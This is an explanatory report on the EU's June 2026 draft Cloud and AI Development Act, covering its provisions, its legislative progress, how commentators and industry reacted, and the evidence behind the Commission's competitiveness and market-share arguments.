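# The Cloud and AI Development Act and the EU's turn from digital regulation to AI industrial policy

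## What the EU regulated before, and what it proposed in June 2026

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) is a draft EU law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2026. It would speed up the building of data centres, support European work on cloud technology and artificial intelligence, and steer public bodies towards cloud services that foreign governments and companies cannot easily control or switch off. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still amend it heavily or never pass it.

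The draft has attracted attention well outside the cloud industry because it comes from the EU, which for about a decade has been known in technology mostly for its rules. Many commentators took CADA as a sign that the EU now wants to build technology as well, and so is turning to industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries through money, purchasing, permits or protection. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the older laws do and what the Commission proposed in June.

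### Three laws that set conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations handle personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to process someone's data, and it may collect only the data its purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of what an organisation holds on them and in many cases demand that it delete the data. After a serious leak, the organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. It may send data out of the EU only under certain safeguards, which matters for cloud services because American companies store so much European data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

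The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, deals with market power. The Commission designates a few very large platforms as "gatekeepers", companies that stand between other businesses and their customers, which must then follow a list of duties and bans. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's or combine personal data from its different services without the user's consent. The DMA also covers cloud computing, but by June 2026 the Commission had not designated any company for its cloud service. It had opened three market investigations into the cloud in November 2025, two of them to decide whether particular providers qualify as gatekeepers.

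The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, the provider must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. Both the AI Act and the GDPR are being revised. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on simpler data protection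 rules in October.

All three laws attach conditions to a product or to a company's conduct, and a regulator punishes those who break them. None of them funds data centres or the training of models, and none requires ministries to buy from European suppliers. The AI Act comes closest to practical support because it obliges member states to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, but these mostly help companies comply.

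The European Commission makes much the same point in the memorandum accompanying its draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which reviews existing EU law and notes what is missing. The AI Act does not deal with sovereignty, by which the Commission means, roughly, Europe's control over the technology it depends on. The DMA regulates specific behaviour by gatekeepers and has no measures to promote "sovereign" cloud services. Even the Data Act, a 2023 law that makes it easier to change cloud provider, "does not build the road" to a stronger European cloud sector. The Commission was arguing for a new law and had every reason to look for gaps, but its description here matches what the older laws contain.

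The EU also spent money on technology in those years, separately from the three laws it was best known for. It supported "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to powerful computers, and in 2023 it passed a first Chips Act to support semiconductor production.

### Cloud, data centres and compute

Cloud computing means using someone else's computers over a network, on demand, instead of owning them. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), uses the EU cybersecurity agency's formal definition, which describes a "scalable and elastic pool" of resources that customers share. "Elastic" means that customers can use more or less as their needs change.

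The same agency divides cloud services by what the customer gets. With infrastructure, the customer rents processing power, storage or networking, often as a "virtual machine" on which it installs its own operating system. With a platform, it gets tools for building and running its own applications. With an application, it uses finished software, such as an online word processor or a videoconferencing service. Cloud customers therefore include both a town hall that keeps its files in an online office suite and a start-up that rents a thousand chips to train a model.

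All of this runs in data centres, which are buildings full of servers, with the electricity supply, cooling and network connections they need. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. According to the European Commission, three hyperscalers from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market.

AI depends on these buildings for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. A large model consists of billions of numbers, which are adjusted repeatedly during training using enormous amounts of text, images or other data. For the biggest models, this can take many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies can afford to buy and maintain such equipment, so most rent it.

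Running a finished model takes far less computation for each request, but a popular service answers requests all day, and the total adds up. As EPRS explains, a small language model can run on an ordinary computer, while a large one needs powerful servers, in the cloud or elsewhere. Some uses also need an answer almost at once, which favours a nearby data centre. EPRS's *Cloud and AI Development act* (2025) describes how providers can slim a model down and run it directly on users' devices. This takes some load off data centres but does little for training large models.

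The Commission's impact assessment for CADA identified two problems: too little computing capacity in the EU and too much dependence on foreign providers. EPRS treats them as consecutive stages of one value chain, since cloud services depend on data centres, but one problem can be reduced without reducing the other. If an American hyperscaler builds a large data centre in Spain, the EU has more computing capacity but is no less dependent on foreign providers. Dependence falls without any new capacity when a European provider wins a ministry's contract from an American one and uses servers it already had. CADA would address both problems, with different tools for each.

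### The package of 3 June 2026

The Commission presented CADA as part of a Technological Sovereignty Package, which contained two draft laws, a strategy and a roadmap, according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). Only the draft laws could become binding. The strategy and the roadmap set out what the Commission intends to do and would like others to do.

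The other draft law is the Chips Act 2.0, a revision of the 2023 act. It aims to promote investment in advanced semiconductors, make their supply less fragile, and create demand for chips by getting chipmakers to work more closely with the industries that use them. The Commission wants lawmakers to read it together with CADA. The two drafts are connected because chips are the most important component of an AI data centre.

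The Open Source Strategy concerns software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. The Commission's interest in such software is about both money and control. The strategy puts the EU's yearly spending on American proprietary IT products and services at €264 billion, a figure cited by Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Commission plans to promote open alternatives, including social media tools, and to help open-source developers turn their projects into viable businesses, partly through public purchasing.

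The last piece is a strategic roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy. Its aims include limiting the electricity that digital technology uses. CADA would tie in with the roadmap by encouraging operators to build energy-efficient data centres, and would use an EU rating scheme to identify them.

### How CADA is organised

The draft pursues three objectives, which Digital Watch's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act* gives as research, capacity and autonomy. They correspond to its three main working parts:

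- Title II, research and deployment. It would set up two programmes, a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative, which the EU would carry out jointly with member states. Their subjects would include energy-efficient computing, European technology for every layer of the cloud, and frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.
- Title III, data centre capacity. Every member state would have to designate at least one acceleration zone, an area where data centres get faster permits and planned energy supply. The Commission could also select individual data centres as strategic projects and so give them favourable treatment. The aim is to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years.
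- Title IV, autonomy. It would create one EU-wide system for grading how well a cloud service is protected from foreign control and disruption, with four levels. Member states would assess which public activities need which level, and public buyers would have to follow the result.

The draft would also have public bodies favour open-source software when they build their systems, and share the software they develop themselves.

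Inside Global Tech sorts these measures by whether they would affect supply or demand. Faster permits and strategic projects would affect supply by making data centres easier to build. Grading cloud services would affect demand by directing public customers towards some providers. A further rule, under which public buyers give some credit for a bidder's contribution to European industry, would also affect demand.

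Title IV is also the part of CADA that most resembles the older laws. Cloud companies that wanted public customers would have to meet legal and technical requirements, and nearly all of them would have to reach at least the lowest level. The GDPR similarly makes access conditional on meeting requirements, but its purpose is different. A data protection rule is supposed to leave a customer indifferent between a French company and an American one, provided that both comply. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) note in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, that the Commission presents CADA as a way to reduce overreliance on certain providers.

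### How the proposal could become law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission drafts a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU decide on it. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) are directly elected, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, its official summary of the file, confirms that the two have equal weight on CADA, so neither can pass the law without the other.

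The Parliament and the Council each first work out their own version. In the Parliament, one MEP, the rapporteur, drafts a report with amendments. A committee votes on it, and the full Parliament can then confirm or change the result. In the Council, national officials go through the text line by line until enough governments can support a common position, usually at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text. If both the Parliament and the Council approve it, it becomes law. CADA would be a regulation, so it would apply in every member state without national laws to carry it out.

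The time from proposal to adoption varies widely. The DMA took less than two years, the AI Act a little over three and the GDPR more than four. As of December 2026, CADA has been a proposal for six months.

MEPs have begun to set out what they want from the draft. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covered the Parliament's report on it on 11 November 2026. According to the English version, *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), MEPs wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and to help its own tech industry grow and compete. The Commission makes a similar case, so the MEPs behind the report do not seem to dispute the draft's direction. A report does not settle the Parliament's position until MEPs have voted on it, and EPRS still classed CADA as legislation in progress on 18 November.

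The Council has moved more slowly. Its presidency rotates among member countries every six months and largely sets the pace of work. Ireland, which holds it from July to December 2026, included CADA among the files it meant to advance, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of Europe's national internet domain registries. A commentary on the website DRSS reported that Ireland aimed only to produce a progress report by the end of the year, which describes how far the talks have come and does not bind any government. When telecommunications ministers met on 1 December, they talked mainly about satellite services and the security of AI, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026).

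Trilogues need a Council position, so on that timetable they can hardly begin before 2027, when Lithuania takes over the presidency. Inside Global Tech expects the grading of cloud services to be one of the main disputes in those talks. Advisory bodies give their opinions in the meantime. The European Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, has put its Dutch member René Jansen in charge of an opinion on CADA, and he has held a stakeholder consultation to prepare it. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has to follow that opinion.

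## The claim that Europe moved from writing rules to building

### How commentators put it

techUK, the trade association of British technology companies, made the claim most plainly in a briefing for members, which appeared on 4 June in Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026). It contrasted the new package with the main laws of the past decade: the GDPR, the DMA, the AI Act, the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on illegal content and other online harms. techUK said the package "signals a shift" because the Commission now concentrates on technological capacity. As evidence, it cited the mix of tools, including infrastructure investment, changes to public purchasing and money for innovation. It also thought the EU was now "building ecosystems rather than regulating individual technologies", since the Commission treats chips, cloud services, AI, software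 and electricity as parts of one system.

This judgement covered the whole package, and some of techUK's best evidence for it comes from the Chips Act 2.0, such as cross-border projects to make advanced chips with coordinated public and private investment. techUK also warned its members not to overstate CADA's immediate effect, because only a small share of public sector work might need the strictest protection. Its main practical concern was getting the UK recognised as a trusted country, so that British cloud companies could keep selling to European public bodies.

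Latawiec (2026), in *Le paquet souveraineté technologique, en clair*, calls the package "une politique industrielle par la régulation", an industrial policy carried out through regulation. Latawiec welcomes the new rules and directs public affairs at Cloud Temple, a French cloud company that could win contracts under them. Her description fits CADA more closely than the claim that Europe moved from writing rules to building, because the EU would be using a legal requirement to create a market. Public buyers would have to ask for proof that a cloud service is sovereign, and auditors could check that proof.

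Other commentators focused more on procurement than on building. In *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, published on the French news site ElectronLibre on the day of the proposal, Szczepanski (2026) wrote that CADA primarily brings digital sovereignty into European procurement law, the rules on how public bodies buy. She mentioned the data centre measures and the Leadership Initiatives, but expected the cloud sovereignty rules to dominate the debate. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US* also puts stricter procurement at the centre of the draft. On this reading, CADA is mostly another set of conditions, though these apply to the customer as well as the supplier.

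Szczepanski also counted 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the draft's 129 pages and found no definition. Latawiec, however, credits the Commission with the first official legal definition of technological sovereignty, roughly Europe's ability to develop, control and scale up its critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data. Both can be right, because Szczepanski was writing about the draft regulation and Latawiec about the whole package. A ministry could not use a definition that broad to choose a cloud service. For that, CADA relies on the detailed requirements attached to its four assurance levels, and a service would be sovereign to the extent that it met them.

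The EU had also tried to build before, contrary to what the claim implies. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* reports that the EU spent billions on cloud initiatives while European providers were losing market share. One result was Gaia-X, a project to connect European cloud services. Raconteur considers CADA new because it would turn sovereignty from a political aspiration into binding rules. If so, the main change in June 2026 was the EU's decision to back its building efforts with law.

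### A mixed reception

The first reactions differed even on whom the draft favoured. *Beyond the headlines* (2026), a note from the public affairs consultancy FleishmanHillard, cites two of them. An association representing large American technology companies spoke of "progressive market shutdown", while an article in Euractiv described the provisions as "keen to keep Americans on side".

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, objected at once. The title of Peters's (2026) article for the association, written on 3 June, states the main charge: *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the association's argument that member states would have to reserve some uses for providers meeting sovereignty levels that non-EU companies "would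 be unable to meet by default", even if they offered a better service or a lower price.

Markeviciute's article, which Euronews republished on 22 June, also covers critics with quite different complaints. The Swedish MEP Jörgen Warborn accepted stricter rules where national security is at stake, but wanted less sensitive areas left open to foreign investment, since most of the world's wealth is outside the EU. He also asked for simpler rules and better prospects of a return for investors. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla wanted a more centralised way of testing how much member states depend on foreign technology. Nextcloud, a German software company, thought the draft did not go far enough and wanted it to cover private companies as well. Markeviciute herself thought that the EU could not triple its data centre capacity without "intrusive market engineering", and that CADA amounts to that.

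By November, EPRS reported, several EU stakeholders supported the proposal, and those who called it discriminatory were mostly from outside the EU. But on 1 July CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, had warned that CADA would increase dependence on American technology because most independent providers could not meet the draft's conditions for sovereignty (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). The Commission replied that sovereignty does not depend on a provider's nationality.

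CCIA and CISPE could both be right. The higher levels might exclude American companies and also be too demanding for small European ones, which would leave public buyers with few suppliers. In *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, Précsényi, who works for the software company Elastic, suggests that the sovereignty rules may succeed only if Europe can build the conditions to support them.

### From the action plan to the draft

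The idea of such a law goes back to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. In its AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, the Commission announced the goal of tripling data centre capacity and argued that Europe needed to rely more on highly secure cloud capacity based in the EU. These became the two aims of the later draft.

The public consultation opened that day and had closed by 3 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Access to cloud and data markets across the EU and the US*. The European Commission counted 436 responses, 243 to its questionnaire and 193 to a separate call for evidence. It also held more than 100 bilateral meetings, a round table with the heads of European cloud companies and another with the American Chamber of Commerce. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026), its formal study of the draft's likely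 effects, records that 80% of those who responded on the subject thought it important for the EU to rely less on foreign cloud and AI providers. Organisations that answer such consultations usually have a stake in the result, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion.

In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI Strategy to get important industries and public bodies to use AI. Under its "AI first" principle, organisations should consider what AI could do for them whenever they review how they work. This could raise demand for AI without helping European suppliers, and the Commission later acknowledged in the impact assessment that the strategy had no concrete measures aimed at European services.

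In Council conclusions of 5 December 2025, the member states then made a more specific request, asking for CADA to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services, partly to deal with foreign laws that reach into the EU. According to the Commission's summary, ministers had "highly critical use cases" in mind. The draft goes further and would also require public bodies to meet at least the lowest assurance level for ordinary cloud purchases.

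The draft was late. In March 2026, *Delays, uncertainty, and expectations* (Szczepanski, 2026) described repeated delays and an unusual lack of detail about the Commission's plans. At least part of the explanation is that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission body that checks impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead, rejected the Act's assessment twice (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2026).

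The Board discussed the first version on 14 January. It found that the Commission's staff had not established why European cloud companies struggled to compete, and had not clearly defined "sovereign solutions" or "EU-made". It called the benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". It also asked how EU-funded research would outdo the efforts of global hyperscalers on energy efficiency.

The staff submitted a revised version on 25 February, and the Board rejected that too. It wrote that the most important measures were still too vague to assess, that the benefits appeared overestimated, and that the staff had not properly counted the cost of changing providers. The Board also asked which sovereign services European companies did not yet offer, and how much time and money they would need to develop equivalents. A second negative opinion is normally final, although the department in charge can seek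 political guidance on whether to continue.

The Commission submitted a third version on 30 April, and the Board approved it on 8 May, less than four weeks before the proposal. The Board still wanted a better explanation of how public buyers would use criteria other than price and what switching providers would cost. It also asked why one measure to reduce dependence favoured suppliers from outside the country the EU depends on, rather than suppliers from within the EU.

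The Board judges the quality of the evidence and leaves the political choice to others. Still, most of its detailed objections concerned sovereign cloud services and public purchasing, the measures that would help European suppliers most directly. This suggests that the Commission had decided to help these suppliers before it could show what the help would achieve.

### Two legal bases

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and every proposal must name the treaty articles it relies on. CADA relies on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

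Article 114 is the usual basis for single market laws. It allows the EU to harmonise national rules by replacing or aligning them, so that a company can operate across borders on the same terms. France, for example, has its own certification scheme for secure cloud services, SecNumCloud, which includes some sovereignty criteria. If other countries set up their own schemes, a provider would have to satisfy each one separately. The EU could use Article 114 to introduce a common scheme.

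Article 173, on industry, gives the EU much less power. *Legal Foundations for a New EU Industrial Policy* (2024), a working paper from Luiss University in Rome, classes it as a "weak competence" dating from the Maastricht Treaty. The EU may support, coordinate or supplement what the member states do for their industries. Under Article 173(3), the Parliament and the Council can adopt specific measures for this purpose, but they may not harmonise national laws. The EU also may not use these powers for anything that could distort competition.

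The European Commission explains how it divides CADA between the two articles in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for a law:

| Part of CADA | Legal basis | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI Leadership Initiatives (Title II) | Article 173(3) | European research too seldom leads to products in wide use |
| Data centre capacity (Title III) | Article 114 | Permits and sustainability requirements differ between countries |
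| Cloud assurance levels and public purchasing (Title IV) | Article 114 | Buying practices and sovereignty criteria differ between countries |

The division is less clear in the memorandum accompanying the draft. There, the Commission also cites the shortage of computing capacity to justify using Article 173(3), because the shortage holds back European industry. But a law that changes national permit procedures needs Article 114, whatever its economic purpose.

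As a result, the programmes that look most like traditional industrial policy are based on the weaker power, while most of CADA's binding rules are based on the article that also supports the DMA and the AI Act. The treaties partly explain what Latawiec calls "industrial policy through regulation". They give the EU far more legal power to set common rules than to run its own industrial policy, so it tends to pursue industrial aims through rules.

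That approach carries a legal risk. In a 2000 judgment on tobacco advertising, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law based on what is now Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve the single market. The Commission therefore says the cloud rules are meant to address differences between national criteria and help customers check what sellers mean by "sovereign". But one objective in its impact assessment is to raise European providers' share of the European market to 30% by 2035. A company that lost contracts because of CADA could cite that target as evidence that the rules were really meant to help its competitors.

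### What would make the claim true

The claim is that the EU has begun to build and that it is leaving rule-writing behind. The second part needs separate evidence, because CADA would itself create many new duties. For the first, US and Chinese programmes suggest what would count as building. According to the European Commission, the US has sped up permits for data centres and offered them federal land, and it supports exports of AI technology in packages reserved for American providers. China has coordinated the construction of data centres since 2022 and concentrated them in the west of the country, and its public bodies have bought much more data centre capacity. In both countries, the government is trying to change what companies build or who gets the business.

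For the EU, the most visible sign of building would be data centre capacity that companies would not have added without CADA. The Commission expects capacity to grow by about 12% a year without the law, which would more than double it in seven years. Only growth beyond that could be attributed to CADA, regardless of who owned the new data centres.

Public money would be further evidence if it were new and already committed. The draft provides only that the Leadership Initiatives "may be supported" by existing EU programmes and by member states. Little would have changed if the initiatives only renamed research grants that the EU would have paid anyway.

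Industrial policy also tends to involve officials choosing between projects. Quicker permits for every data centre in an acceleration zone would favour data centres over other buildings, but officials would not have to decide which data centre most deserved help. The Commission would have to make such decisions when it selected strategic projects and when it recognised frontier AI priority projects, which would receive public computing power. The effect of these choices would depend on the support attached to them, since a title without money or chips would hardly affect what companies built.

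It is harder to tell whether CADA would steer demand to European suppliers, partly because the Commission describes its intentions in two ways. It writes in the draft's recitals that the Leadership Initiatives should ensure that public bodies and private companies take up services from European providers. But in the impact assessment it insists that sovereignty "should not be equated with 'European'", much as it told CISPE. If American hyperscalers could reach the levels that most public buyers needed, the rules might make their services safer to use without moving much business to European companies. The Commission's target of a 30% market share for European providers, up from about 15% now, gives a way to measure any shift.

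## The competitiveness argument

The Commission wants European cloud companies to win more of the market partly because it expects the EU economy to grow faster as a result. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) contains the full case, which has five steps:

1. Cloud computing and AI make companies and public services more productive, and the EU needs this for long-term growth.
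2. The EU has too few data centres to meet demand and buys most of its cloud services from American companies.
3. As a result, users pay more, investment goes elsewhere, and foreign governments and companies can interrupt services that Europeans rely on.
4. The market will not correct this on its own, because American companies have a long lead, customers find it hard to leave them, and European companies struggle to grow beyond their home countries.
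5. The EU should therefore act, both on computing capacity and on dependence.

The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### What Draghi recommended

Much of the argument comes from the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. According to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, Draghi found that lower productivity accounts for around 70% of the gap in GDP per person between the EU and the US. He attributed about two-thirds of the difference in productivity since 2000 to the technology sector. According to EPRS's summary, he concluded that Europe needs computing power and AI to digitise its economy, which would drive growth and eventually raise living standards.

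His report also set off a political debate. The American legal publication Lawfare recounts that France had called for an industrial policy for the cloud for years, while free-market countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark resisted. By 2026 most of the northern sceptics had accepted the French view.

According to the European Commission, Draghi wanted Europe to regain control over data and cloud services, expand its own computing capacity, and attract money and talent for innovation. But he thought it was too late for Europe to build general rivals to the American hyperscalers, because the enormous investment required would come at the expense of industries where Europe had better prospects. He thought Europe should instead keep a foothold in areas where it needs control of the technology, such as security and encryption.

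CADA follows him on computing capacity. It also takes up his complaint about public purchasing, where differing national rules create costs that often only large foreign companies can bear. It leaves the shortage of capital mostly to other EU plans. It departs from him most clearly by aiming for a 30% market share for European providers by 2035, which is much more than a foothold. In its first opinion on the impact assessment, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission's staff to justify the target better. In its second, it objected that some assumptions the staff acknowledged choosing arbitrarily, including the rise in market share, seemed to drive the estimated benefits.

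### The market shares

The share figures come from *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), a press release by Synergy Research Group, an American market research company. European providers' share of their local market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70%. The Commission gives their share as "over 70%" in the draft's memorandum and "around 70%" in the impact assessment. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

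Synergy measures revenue from infrastructure, platforms and hosted private cloud (servers that a provider runs for a single customer). It leaves out finished software such as online office suites, which the European Commission says non-European companies also dominate. Synergy's figures for Europe include the UK, one of the region's two largest markets, so they do not describe the EU exactly. They also do not show where the servers are, because a German company's payment to Amazon counts as American revenue even if the data centre is in Frankfurt.

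Other estimates differ somewhat. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* covered an earlier Synergy release in which the European share fell from 27% to 13% and the three hyperscalers held 72%. Raconteur cites an AI Now Institute report in which the European share had already dropped from 26% to 10% by 2020. In all these estimates, European companies lost roughly half their share or more.

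European providers' cloud revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Since 2022 they have roughly kept pace with the market, so the Commission faces a situation in which their share is low but has stopped falling.

### Capacity, costs and the use of AI

AI adoption among European companies rose by almost half between 2024 and 2025, even though demand for data centre space was outrunning new supply. If a lack of data centres were holding companies back, adoption should have been slow while capacity was short. The Commission says that only 13.5% of companies use AI and partly blames infrastructure and cost, but that figure is from 2024. By 2025 the share had reached 20.0%, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

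Differences between countries only partly support the Commission's view. Denmark (42%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%) have the highest shares of companies using AI, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a digest of Eurostat data. All three have a lot of data centre capacity for their population. So does Ireland, yet only 20.2% of Irish companies use AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the CSO, the national statistics office. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives a figure of just 9.3% for Cyprus, but a Cypriot company can use a data centre in Frankfurt for most purposes. Skills, company size and the mix of industries probably matter more than distance to the servers.

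Studies of particular industries point to other obstacles. An article on the OECD's AI website, *The European Union is deploying AI across strategic sectors*, finds that fragmented data and a lack of trust hold back AI in health care. In manufacturing, drug and electronics companies are well ahead of textile and food producers in using AI. ECIPE (2025), a free-market think tank in Brussels, blames restrictive software licences and overlapping EU rules, and says that a lack of technology is not the problem.

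Capacity could still matter for heavier uses. The adoption surveys count any company that uses at least one AI technology, so a firm whose marketing team uses a chatbot counts as much as one that runs its factories with AI. Training and running large models takes far more computing power, and the French AI developer Mistral has warned that a lack of data centres could delay both in Europe.

The Commission's evidence on costs is mixed. Asking prices for space in shared data centres have risen by 51% since 2022, which is consistent with a shortage. For cloud services, the Commission cites reports that European providers charge less than the hyperscalers, in one case five to ten times less, and infers that Europeans may be overpaying. But it also writes in the same document that the hyperscalers' size allows them to offer "cheaper and broader services". The consultancy Asterès estimates that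 Europeans spend €264 billion a year on American software and cloud services, and the Commission uses this figure to approximate the business that European providers miss. Europe has not lost that amount, because the customers received services for their money and would have had to pay someone for them.

The Commission's argument is stronger when it describes what can happen to customers who have no alternative. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many data centres use to run virtual machines, customers reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%.

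The Commission notes that 58% of the world's data centre investment over five years went to the US. But American cloud companies were investing about €10 billion a quarter in Europe by mid-2025, up from the little over €4 billion reported in an earlier Synergy Research Group release, *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share*. That spending eases the capacity shortage but also strengthens the companies Europe depends on.

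### Why European companies fell behind

The Commission attributes the lost market share mostly to differences in size. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, whereas OVHcloud, a leading French provider, made capital investments of €361 million in the whole financial year. Amazon offers around 200 cloud services and OVHcloud about 80. Most customers mainly need email, file storage, databases and processing power, which European companies also sell, but many prefer to buy everything from one supplier. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, calls the American companies' investment "an impossible hill to climb" for any serious challenger.

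European companies also depend heavily on their home markets. The German provider IONOS earned 56% of its 2024 revenue in Germany, and nearly 90% of the customers of Italy's Aruba are Italian. Differing national rules and certificates make it expensive to expand across borders, and Europe's capital markets are also divided along national lines. The mobile phone industry used a common standard, GSM, to combine the products of many smaller firms across Europe, but cloud providers mostly chose to specialise, stay in one region or become partners of the hyperscalers. Some telecoms companies became little more than resellers.

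The argument that Europe's cloud providers fell behind for lack of policy rests largely on the US government's role as a customer. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a $600 million cloud contract, and several American companies later won larger ones. These contracts brought in steady revenue and pushed the companies to build very secure services. European providers had nothing comparable. In 2024 only about 3% of the public IT contracts in the EU's tender database were for cloud and AI computing services. But Amazon had been selling cloud services for years when it won the CIA contract, so the government strengthened an existing lead. Europe's own public spending on the cloud, including Gaia-X, also did not stop its providers' decline.

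Scale and capital therefore seem to explain more than the lack of a cloud policy does, and the fragmented market made both problems worse. Fragmentation is also a policy failure, but the EU could address it without favouring anyone. ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), a brief from an American law and economics centre, recommends roughly this approach: faster permits, more grid capacity, deeper capital markets and pooled demand for capable providers located in the EU, whatever their nationality. CADA contains some of these measures, but it would do little about capital.

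### Whether the market would correct itself

A market failure occurs when a market left to itself produces a worse result than it could, for example because buyers lack information. A small market share is not a failure in this sense. The European Commission does identify an information problem in the cloud market, where customers cannot easily compare providers and have no reliable way to check a seller's claim that its service is "sovereign". It also describes a coordination failure, since investors, energy companies and public authorities do not plan new data centres together.

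Customers also get locked in to hyperscalers, which attract start-ups with free credits worth up to $100,000 at Amazon. Leaving later can mean paying fees and rebuilding software. This seriously hinders competition, but the Commission leaves it to the Data Act and competition cases. The information problem is a stronger justification for CADA because a common grading scheme would address it directly. However, that problem would not justify giving European suppliers an advantage in public tenders.

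Demand has already begun to change without the law. In February, Gartner (2026), an American research company, forecast that European spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise from $6.9 billion in 2025 to $12.6 billion in 2026 and $23.1 billion in 2027. It also expected a fifth of current workloads to move from global to local providers. The Commission doubts that European companies will benefit much, since Amazon alone is investing €7.8 billion in a sovereign cloud for the EU.

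New companies can still break into the market. In July 2025 the British competition authority found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in the cloud (IE University, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX had entered Synergy's worldwide top ten for the first time, while Amazon had lost three percentage points of market share in a year (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Both newcomers are American and can raise enormous sums, which suggests that a lack of capital keeps European challengers out more than customer loyalty does. European alternatives are growing but remain a fraction of the hyperscalers' size (Euronews, *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?*, 2026).

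### Owning the cloud or using it

Even if the EU could raise its providers' market share, it is disputed whether the economy would grow faster. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Blancato (2026) writes that Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, and that this dependence widens its innovation gap with the US. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) calls for Europe to build credible alternatives as well as regulate the dominant companies. In a white paper supporting EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure, IE.F argues that Europe already has competitive providers but too few customers use them.

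ECIPE takes the opposite view in *EuroStack’s Hypocrisy*. It argues that a purely European cloud would draw money and skilled people away from AI, chips and advanced manufacturing, and that tens of thousands of European businesses already do well with American services. Before the Commission published its draft, Barczentewicz (2026) warned in *Build, don’t block* that a strict law would impose most of its costs on European users.

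The past decade supports ECIPE on one point, that EU companies evidently did not need a European supplier to adopt cloud services. The share of EU companies that buy these services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, and European providers were losing market share for much of that time.

The direct gain from owning more of the industry would also be small. At the market's 2024 size, another 15 percentage points of market share would bring European providers about €9 billion a year in revenue, or roughly 0.05% of the EU's GDP. The market is growing by about a quarter a year, so the gain would be larger by 2035, but any big effect on growth would have to come indirectly, through research, skills and new companies that develop around the providers.

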